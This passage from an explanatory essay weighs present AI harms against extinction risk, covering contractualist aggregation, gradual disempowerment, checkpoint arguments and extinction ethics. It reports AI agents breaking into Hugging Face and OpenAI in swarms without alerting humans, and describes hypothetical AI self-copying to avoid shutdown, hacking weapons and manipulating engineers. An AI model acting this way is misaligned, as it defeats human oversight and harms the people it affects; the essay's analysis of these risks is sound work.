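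Curran then applies this to AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can afford one of two projects:

- *Medical treatment.* Ten patients who would certainly die will almost certainly live.
- *AI security research.* For each of 100 million people, the lifetime risk of dying in an AI catastrophe falls from one in a million to one in two million.

The research saves 50 lives in expectation (100 million × 0.0000005), while the treatment saves only ten. Curran nevertheless argues that Arthur must treat the patients, because each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million others gains only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved.

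Many people who refuse to add up delays would still add up claims closer in size, and would save ten people from paralysis before one person from death. Curran thinks this doesn't justify choosing the AI research. If a child were choking across the road, you would be wrong to stay where you are because of a tiny risk that a car will kill you as you cross. Since that risk doesn't excuse letting one child die, she reasons, many people's tiny risks can't together justify letting ten patients die. Arthur also can't tell the patients that 50 other people would have died in their place, because almost certainly nobody would have died, and otherwise 100 million would have.

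*If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies the same reasoning to charity (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets). It argues that each person's claim to a small cut in existential risk is weak compared with the claims of the world's poorest people, whom donors can help a great deal with high confidence. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* adds that only actual people can give us the kind of reasons contractualism requires, so a person we know is in trouble takes priority over a victim who may not exist.

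Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reaches the opposite conclusion while still holding that headaches can never outweigh a death. He imagines that 100 Texans face certain death, while eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them will die. Saving the New Yorkers saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis would save them because each of them could die, and a harm that serious counts against the Texans' deaths even when it is unlikely.

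He supports this with a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, though nobody knows which 800. Each person's risk is again only one in 10,000. If such small risks never counted against a certain death, we would have to save a single Californian, Ted, and let the 800 die. Few people would accept that, and the example is a strong objection to looking only at each person's prospects in advance. It is a weaker objection to Curran's point about Arthur, because in the lottery we know that 800 people will die.

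Contractualists could also put catastrophe first if the cut in risk were large enough. Curran says each person's claim is weak because long-term projects reduce a risk only slightly, however high it was to begin with. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points would give every living person a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, which is 2,000 times the chance Arthur's research offers. If someone could remove the whole of Hubinger's 10%, each of us would have a substantial claim, because nobody has to run a one-in-ten risk of death to save a stranger.

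Extinction within ten years is uncertain, but it would also have identifiable victims, since it would kill Williams, Mobley and everybody else alive at the time. Many present harms are more certain, but their victims are harder to identify. Some of the 1.1 billion rejections may well have been unfair, for example, but it may be impossible to say who would have got which job. The argument from identified victims is a good reason to compensate Williams, but a much weaker reason to reform police software, because reform protects people whom nobody can yet name.

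### Someone is doing wrong now

In Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them*, Talia Ringer, a professor who works on AI tools for writing proofs, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to ordinary negligence. OpenAI presented the episode as a frightening result of its models' growing abilities. But Ringer writes that OpenAI also revealed in its report that it had disabled the models' safeguards before the test and had not used routine monitoring that could have prevented the break-in. In Ringer's view, talk of rogue AI lets companies "launder" such negligence by shifting responsibility to their tools.

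Gebru made a related charge in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", meaning that it leaves no one to blame.

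Wrongdoing affects priorities because people who wrong someone owe that person a remedy. New York could not have justified keeping Williams in jail by arguing that the money needed to process his release would save more lives elsewhere. Müller and Spielkamp argue more generally that benefits to other people can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. This principle limits what companies and governments may do to people, but it gives less guidance to a charity that has wronged nobody and is deciding where to send its money.

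Accountability is a weaker reason to put present harms first than it appears, because companies are also wronging everyone today if they really are risking a catastrophe. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) compares AI development to releasing the brakes of a cable car at the top of a steep San Francisco hill without knowing where the tracks lead or whether anything is in the way. The essay treats warnings of extinction with suspicion, but its comparison supports Coxon's complaint that the companies are gambling with people's lives.

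Critics often reply that the companies' fears are a sales pitch. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. He sees reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but told Democracy Now! that he considers their fears sincere. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* reported that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for international rules in September 2026. Altman warned that AI could concentrate power in a few hands as well as escape control. Ringer accepts that many employees are sincere, but expects that rules slowing development would shut out smaller competitors and leave the companies' own conduct alone. Ringer may be right about the rules, but we can't judge how dangerous the companies' products are from their motives.

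Holding someone to account is hard even for present harms. The families who sued Character.AI settled without a verdict, and the company went bankrupt before the end of the year.

### Who bears the burden

Jecker and colleagues ask who gets to decide which dangers count. They argue that technology leaders have a conflict of interest because they profit from the industry whose ethics they are shaping. A 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidelines found that more than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none from Africa or South America. Jecker and her colleagues say that when extinction dominates the discussion, people overlook biased algorithms, invented facts, lost creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender.

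Jecker explained the pattern in University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, saying that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry about losing a job, a loan or a chance of parole because of a biased algorithm. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023, made the point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In their joint reply for DAIR, the four wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants under automated border surveillance and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

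Many philosophers accept the principle behind this, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. How far the principle changes the ranking depends on how much extra weight the worse off get. If saving one of the poorest people counted ten times as much as saving anyone else, saving 100,000 of them would count as much as saving a million other people, still far short of Gowers's eight million. Many of his eight million would also be poor, since extinction would kill people in Mozambique as well as California.

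The poor would not share equally in the rewards, though. If AI makes its owners rich and nobody dies, most of the gain may go to investors, while people in poor countries will have run the same risk for much less. Nobody has asked people in Mozambique, for example, whether they accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction, so Jecker's complaint that the wrong people set the agenda applies to catastrophic risk too.

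Longtermists answer that future people have even less of a voice. Jecker and colleagues quote Ord, who thinks that neglecting humanity's future privileges "a tiny minority of humans" over all those yet to be born. A familiar reply is that people who never exist suffer no wrong. Jecker and colleagues also point out that ethics need not start from impartiality between strangers. *Ubuntu*, a tradition in sub-Saharan Africa that centres on community, can allow some partiality towards people living now. But it often treats past, present and future generations as one community, so it doesn't justify ignoring the future.

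### Learning from what we can see

A practical reason to begin with present harms is that people can find out what works. If police departments must check facial recognition matches against other evidence, an auditor can count the false arrests before and after, whereas nobody can observe whether a laboratory's new safety method has reduced the chance of extinction. Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we won't do the hard work of addressing those we already have. They want institutions that reduce present risks and can respond to new ones as we learn about them.

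Müller and Spielkamp give a small example from AlgorithmWatch, which studied how language models handled regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. It found that safeguards against misinformation didn't properly recognise regional candidates. A company can fix this flaw and test the fix at the next election.

Lessons learned this way may not carry over to the larger danger. An audit for age bias compares how software treats two groups of applicants, so it won't show whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. But some catastrophic risks do produce observable warnings, such as the break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI can learn from the Hugging Face episode that it should leave safeguards on and watch its tests, which would be useful whether a company loses some data in the next escape or something far worse happens. The argument from learning therefore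 favours problems that people can measure, including some that safety researchers already study. Some writers go further and argue that fixing present problems is itself a way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The questions these arguments answer

Each argument bears mainly on one of the four questions that "Which is more serious?" runs together:

| Argument | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|
| Present harms are certain | Which is worse in expectation? |
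| Their victims are identifiable | Which deserves the next unit of effort? |
| Someone is doing wrong now | Which is the graver wrong? |
| The burden falls on the badly off | Which deserves the next unit of effort? |
| We learn from harms we can observe | Which deserves the next unit of effort? |

The fit isn't perfect. For example, a duty to compensate a victim also affects where the wrongdoer should spend money, and someone who gives extra weight to the badly off could include that weight in an expected-value calculation. But none of the five arguments shows that present harms are worse than extinction would be if it happened. Lazar and colleagues could accept everything Parfit says about the loss of humanity's future and still advise a government to deal with the hiring software first.

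## The view that the two are one problem

If biased hiring software and human extinction had the same causes and the same cures, nobody would have to choose between them. Several writers argue for something close to this, but they mean different things by it:

- *The causal version:* present harms help to bring about a catastrophe.
- *The remedy version:* the same measures reduce both dangers.
- *The coexistence version:* caring about one danger doesn't stop anyone from caring about the other.

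One version of this view can be true without the others. For example, washing your hands protects against both colds and cholera, but colds don't cause cholera.

### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

Toby Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh argues that one could also build up slowly, and she distinguishes two kinds of risk:

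- *Decisive risk* is the chance of an abrupt existential catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.
- *Accumulative risk* is existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms. They wear down society's resilience until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She compares the second kind to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but together they may do irreversible damage. Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people keep their opinions to themselves because of surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of AI-made propaganda, they don't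 trust anyone who tries to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why survivors could never rebuild. She gives no probability for her scenario and acknowledges that researchers need better ways to tell when accumulating damage is becoming critical.

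Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They borrow the term "risk factor" from Ord, for something that wouldn't destroy humanity by itself but makes it more likely that something else will, or leaves us less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI was already such a factor in 2022, partly because it shifts power:

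- *Between states.* Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may skimp on safety, invest in autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers.
- *Between states and companies.* When Australia tried to make technology companies pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that struggles to win that fight may also struggle to regulate AI.
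- *Between states and citizens.* Facial recognition and similar tools give governments more knowledge of the people they rule, and more power over them.

This is easier to believe than the 2040 scenario, because it only requires AI to aggravate familiar dangers such as nuclear war. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't measure how much AI adds to those dangers, so the effect could be real but tiny. They also mostly set aside the ways AI could make humanity safer, so they don't claim that it raises total risk.

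### From lost work to lost control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a present harm could lead to a permanent one. It describes how humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy and army so far has needed people.

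Their argument covers many routes at once. One of them, with an insurance company as an invented starting point, goes like this:

1. The company replaces its claims staff with AI because AI is cheaper and its competitors are doing the same. The staff lose their jobs, which is a present harm.
2. Other employers follow, including those that employ highly skilled people. Wages make up less of the national income, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want, because ordinary people have less to spend.
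3. The government collects less tax from workers and more from the profits of AI. It now has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their people.
4. The government automates its police and armed forces. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but the new forces obey, and AI surveillance lets the government stop protests before they grow.
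5. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft laws that few people can understand. Companies that profit from AI spend some of their wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion.
6. By the time people want to reverse all this, they have no work to withhold, they pay little of the tax, and they can't hope that the army will change sides. Their loss of control has become permanent.

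This could happen even if nobody wanted it and every AI obeyed. People might still live comfortably afterwards, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%.

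The third step relies heavily on the comparison with oil states. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, so the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it treats people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs human workers and soldiers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader objection, which he also applies to Kasirzadeh. In both accounts, bad developments reinforce one another and meet hardly any resistance. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for protection against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also thinks the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States.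 He expects societies to take different paths and considers a uniform worldwide loss of control unlikely.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, because firms and countries that keep humans in charge will lose ground to those that don't. Resistance did fail for the weavers. Jedlička doesn't find it entirely comforting either, since a conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their work to it could itself be dangerous. If Jedlička is right, permanent disempowerment is less likely but turmoil is more likely.

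A chain of events is also less likely than any single step in it. Suppose each of the last five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure). The chance that all five happen is then 0.7⁵, or about one in six. That would still be alarming, but society has five more opportunities to break the chain after the insurance company has dismissed its staff. Saving those jobs may not be the easiest way to break it. For example, a law requiring human soldiers might protect democracy better than one requiring human claims staff.

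If present harms do feed a catastrophe, they matter more than their direct victims suggest. Suppose that mass unemployment raised the chance of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points:

0.0001 × 8.2 billion people = 820,000 expected deaths

Anyone who puts extinction first would then have a strong reason to care about lost jobs, but this reason applies only to harms that make a catastrophe more likely. Sewell Setzer's death and Trevis Williams's two days in jail probably did not make extinction more likely, and they were clearly bad regardless.

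### One set of remedies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the extinction warnings are mistaken, but they agree with many of the people who issue them that governments neglect large dangers. They are computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, formerly AI Snake Oil. Narayanan, Lazar and Howard wrote the 2023 reply to the Center for AI Safety. In an October 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that some people responded to Coxon's resignation by believing that extinction was a real and imminent danger, and others by believing that the people warning of it were lying or trying to capture the regulators. They propose a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but wrong and make AI less safe. They expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

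Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies risks that societies already faced and had neglected. Pandemics are their main example. In 2019, before Covid-19, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Even at $2 for everyone on Earth, the total would be about $16 billion a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations made by at least 11 high-level panels since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Even after Covid-19, they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

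They consider cybersecurity even worse, because its experts have no habit of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, since the losses could exceed what insurers can bear. Five years ago, Narayanan was teaching Princeton students that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore think Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet deserves study, though they find it somewhat exaggerated.

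Other damage is slow. Chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor apply Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk to this kind of damage. They add that institutional decay is so widespread that people get used to it, while pandemics are rare enough to forget.

Narayanan and Kapoor credit effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, with championing pandemic preparedness. They accept the effective altruists' expected-value calculations for biological risks but reject extending them to longtermism and to extinction from AI. They also object to treating AI-assisted bioweapons mainly as an AI alignment problem, because a society can defend itself against a pathogen whoever designed it.

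Their general remedy is resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience now to need harsher and less effective measures later. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and call for less sweeping action than either side supposes.

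Much of this overlap is real. Shulman and Thornley take extinction seriously, and most of their $400 billion would go to biological defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want. A government could pay for vaccines without deciding who is right about superintelligence. But resilience works best against people who use AI as a weapon, and it may do little against an AI that can outthink everyone defending against it. Stockpiled vaccines are much less useful against an attacker that can keep designing new diseases. Resilience is therefore enough only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject the extinction warnings.

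The scientists Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, made a related argument in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They thought that an AI could kill everyone only after passing several checkpoints at which humans could intervene:

- *Resources.* AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. It could do without us only if the whole economy were automated, from mines to chip factories.
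- *Weapons.* An AI with control over weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, so governments must not build such weapons.
- *Infrastructure.* People decide whether to build more data centres.
- *Manipulation.* An AI might persuade people to help it, but scammers already use AI to manipulate people, and better education and software would protect against both.

The best case Richards and colleagues make for a shared remedy is manipulation. A habit of checking who is on the phone protects a pensioner from a scammer with a cloned voice, and it could also protect an engineer from an AI trying to get a password. They conclude that working on probable harms such as manipulation may prevent extinction, which they consider improbable.

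Much AI safety research already fits this view. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers that Kasirzadeh conducted with Balint Gyevnar. Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce some risk. Kasirzadeh recommends methods from fields such as aviation, including backup systems and constant monitoring. The review shows that much safety research is useful now, but it doesn't show that the same research would keep a superintelligence under control.

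### Human frailty and checkpoints

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues rebuilt two of these lines of thought in numbered steps to show exactly where they fail. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team has a stake in the dispute, but readers can check the logic for themselves.

By "human frailty" they mean ordinary limitations such as ignorance, haste and greed. The argument from human frailty runs, in slightly simplified form:

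1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So we can reduce the threat by reducing those frailties.
4. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

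Premise 5 fails because a good reason to take one precaution doesn't make another pointless, just as careful driving doesn't make seat belts unnecessary. People may also have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter, since a laboratory can't train its staff to avoid a mistake that nobody has imagined.

Premise 1 is either doubtful or empty. Careful researchers working separately might produce results that become dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that their failure to coordinate is a human frailty too. But on that reading every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty no longer tells anyone what to do. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. Leading experts disagree so sharply about AI that some of them must be badly wrong. Still, many serious AI risks would be smaller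 if people were more careful.

The argument from checkpoints is shorter:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include whether humans build it, give up control of its resources, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and can still switch it off.
3. At every checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So humans can prevent the threat by making good decisions.

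Swoboda and colleagues reject premise 3 for every checkpoint after the superintelligence exists. It could hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for access, make money on financial markets, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is more convincing about weapons and off switches than about mines and chip factories. Even a superintelligence with money and powers of persuasion would need human workers to mine metal until robots could replace them. That would give it a reason to keep people alive for a while, though not to leave them in charge.

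Events have since weakened the idea that AI must wait for humans to grant it access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, yet Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that they also hacked OpenAI itself, working together in swarms without alerting humans.

Full automation is a doubtful checkpoint for a different reason. Richards and colleagues regard each major step towards it as a chance to stop, but Kulveit and colleagues explain that people might not take that chance, because each step is profitable and whoever stops first falls behind.

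The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Swoboda and colleagues find this one more promising, but it works only if people recognise the danger in time and cooperate to avoid it. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, which shows that recognition has improved. Cooperation is harder, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has become a leading opponent of a slowdown. In any case, improving hiring software wouldn't lead to a decision not to build superintelligence, which is a direct measure against extinction risk.

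### Caring about both

Brauner and Chan helped draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they write that the complaint they heard most often was that the statement distracted people from present harms. They call this a false dichotomy and compare AI to the climate crisis, where governments must deal with today's air pollution and disasters while also preventing worse weather later.

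They also argue that the two dangers share some causes. One is that engineers don't know how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. In one health system, an algorithm was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The paperclip AI has a similar fault, since it pursues the target its makers gave it instead of what they wanted.

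Another shared root is competition without enough accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. AI companies have a similar incentive to release powerful models before testing them properly. Brauner and Chan propose four measures that address these causes:

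- public oversight of the computing power and data that AI developers use
- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human oversight of critical decisions
- more funding for safety and for research on AI's social effects, compared with spending on making AI smarter

Their basic claim is plainly true, since Geoffrey Hinton and many other people care about both dangers. But people who care about both still have to decide how to divide their time between them, and Brauner and Chan admit that the work on the two sometimes differs. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that concern about extinction has drawn attention away from present harms.

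### Where the remedies differ

Swoboda and colleagues mention data cleaning as a measure that matters for present harms but may be useless against existential risk. A hospital that removed racial bias from its software's training data would treat its patients more fairly, but a superintelligence trained on perfectly fair data could still resist being switched off. A pause in frontier training may help against existential risk but do little about present harms. During the pause proposed in 2023, employers could have kept using Workday's software and the police could have kept using facial recognition.

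Sometimes a measure against one danger makes the other worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on open release, the practice of letting anyone download a model. Such limits might keep a dangerous AI from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two more conflicts. If a government uses money from AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people can pay their rent, but they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Teaching each AI to do what its owner wants would help prevent a rebellion but not gradual disempowerment, because an obedient AI is a better replacement for the insurance company's staff than an unreliable one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for "substantially different" research and policy. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps,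 because the more people give up by keeping to a limit, the more tempted they are to get round it.

Kasirzadeh wants to unite the two camps, but she thinks the two kinds of existential risk need different kinds of institution. She proposes central control for decisive risk, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and many separate bodies for accumulative risk, which would watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two in a single framework, which would still require building both.

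| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bias from training data | Fairer decisions | Little or none |
| Pausing frontier training | Little for people whom existing software harms | More time to prepare |
| Limiting open release | May reduce transparency and competition | May keep dangerous models from spreading |
| Payments to people who lose their jobs | Replace lost income | May weaken citizens' hold on the state |
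| Better cybersecurity | Fewer thefts and outages | Less damage from attacks, unless the attacker is far cleverer than the defenders |
| Independent audits | Can reveal discrimination | Can reveal models that evade control |

A government largely avoids the choice with the last two measures, and can adopt them without settling the dispute about extinction. It does have to choose when it considers a pause or open release, because those measures help with one danger and do little about the other, or make it worse. Even a measure that helps with both dangers requires decisions about how to use it. An auditor with a hundred hours could spend them testing whether hiring software rejects older applicants or whether a new model would copy itself to avoid being switched off, and she would learn almost nothing about the second question from the first test.

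## Why extinction would be bad, and what people say when asked

How the auditor should divide her hundred hours depends partly on how bad extinction would be. Nearly everyone thinks it would be terrible for an AI to kill all of humanity, but people disagree about why. Some of their reasons would apply even if humanity went extinct without anyone dying early.

Suppose a pandemic threatens to kill everyone. Anna thinks this would be bad because eight billion people would suffer and lose the rest of their lives. Ben agrees, but thinks the absence of people afterwards would be even worse. To describe this kind of disagreement, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state of there being no humans. Similarly, some people fear the pain of dying but not being dead, while others fear both.

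Now imagine that the pandemic spreads over a week. Almost everyone would agree that it gets worse with each death. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by what they think happens when the last person dies:

- On the *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only so far as the process of going extinct is bad. The last death is one more death, and the absence of people afterwards adds nothing.
- On the *further-loss view*, extinction is bad for what is lost afterwards as well as for the deaths. The last death is far worse than the one before it, because it ends humanity's future.
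- On the *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, however bad the process of getting there. The killing is still terrible, but the world is better once nobody is left.

### Only the deaths and the suffering

In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson gave the equivalence view its best-known slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022, *Population ethical intuitions*). Narveson concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. In his view, if everyone freely chose not to have children and the species died out in a little over a century, nothing bad would have happened.

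One route to this neutrality has three steps:

1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. An outcome can be better for someone only if that person exists in both.
3. A person who is never born doesn't exist in both, so creating a happy person makes nothing better.

The same reasoning implies that creating a child whose whole life would be agony makes nothing worse, which hardly any philosopher accepts. A common fix is to say that existing can be worse for someone than never existing, but not better. This avoids the conclusion but needs some reason for treating suffering and happiness so differently. It could also turn the equivalence view into a pro-extinctionist one, since extinction would prevent miserable lives, which is a gain, and the happy lives it prevented would not count as a loss. A defender can reply that happiness may still make up for suffering,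 even if it is never a reason to create someone.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position from contractualism. She considers four things that could make extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would end, living people would suffer or die, and living people would suffer psychologically. In her view, only the harms to living people count, because nobody else would exist to object.

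Those psychological harms could be severe. People who have been through a war or an earthquake often comfort one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world, but people facing extinction couldn't. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the only survivor of a plague wanders through an empty world, crushed by loneliness. So someone who holds the equivalence view can think extinction worse than any other catastrophe and work hard to prevent it. Torres, who mostly holds this view, thinks extinction would be unimaginably terrible.

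### What would be lost afterwards

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's decision to remain celibate. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and if everyone refused, the world would lose all the happiness of later generations. Parfit relies partly on the same loss when he compares extinction with a war that kills 99% of people.

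In the 1970s, Hans Jonas gave a different reason why extinction would be bad. As far as we know, humans are the only creatures that can take moral responsibility for what they do. If we disappeared, he thought, morality would lose its only foothold in the physical world. He concluded that we must never destroy the possibility of morally responsible life in the future. His argument doesn't depend on how many people will live or how happy they will be.

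Other philosophers say extinction would be bad because it would leave projects such as a complete theory of the universe unfinished, because works of art would decay in empty museums, or because no one would remember the dead. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so people who value friendship, singing or jokes have a reason to want humanity to go on.

*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against counting any such value of humanity itself in addition to the welfare of future people. The two could conflict, because if humanity's existence is valuable in itself, that is a reason for humanity to continue even if future people would be miserable. Someone who counts only welfare avoids this problem, but must accept that extinction takes away nothing of value if future lives contain as much suffering as happiness.

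### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates his main argument by comparing a person's existence with a world in which that person never exists:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, though nobody enjoys that good |
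| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, and no worse when it comes to pleasure, since nobody is there to miss the pleasure. He concludes that never existing has one advantage and no disadvantages. He accepts that this holds however much pleasure a life contains, so ninety joyful years with a single pinprick would still be a harm to the person who lived them.

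Few people believe that about the pinprick. Benatar suspects that many accept his comparison until they see where it leads, and he defends it as the best explanation of four common beliefs:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
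- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who was never born, that they didn't.
- We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but we don't mourn the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

Benatar's critics offer other explanations. Thaddeus Metz proposes that starting a life is permissible if and only if that life would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the belief about duties. Rivka Weinberg argues that only people who exist at some point have interests, so creating a miserable child sets back someone's interests, while failing to create a happy one sets back nobody's. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties. When people keep them, the result reverses, because avoiding a miserable child benefits nobody who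 exists, while having a happy child benefits someone who does.

That is a good reply to Weinberg, but Benatar's own argument is open to the same complaint. He judges the absence of pain to be better by the interests of the person who would have felt it. By that standard, pleasure is also better than its absence, because the person who would have enjoyed it has an interest in it. He doesn't apply the standard to pleasure, and he justifies this by saying that the asymmetry explains the four beliefs. His conclusion is therefore only as secure as those beliefs and his explanation of them.

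Benatar's argument, even if right, doesn't justify killing people. His asymmetry concerns whether to start a life, and people who are already alive usually have a strong interest in continuing to live. According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), a discussion of his book of that name, he thinks there is a powerful moral reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means, which include not having children and choosing abortion but exclude murder and forced abortion. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to disappear for the sake of the rest of nature, also rejects killing. Its motto is "May we live long and die out." A few radical environmentalists have endorsed killing everyone, but they are rare even among people who think being extinct would be better.

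### An AI that ends humanity

The three views differ most clearly in cases where an AI ends humanity without violence, either by killing everyone in an instant or by persuading everyone, through honest argument, to stop having children.

| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible | Terrible, and worse still for the lost future | Terrible while it happens, better afterwards |
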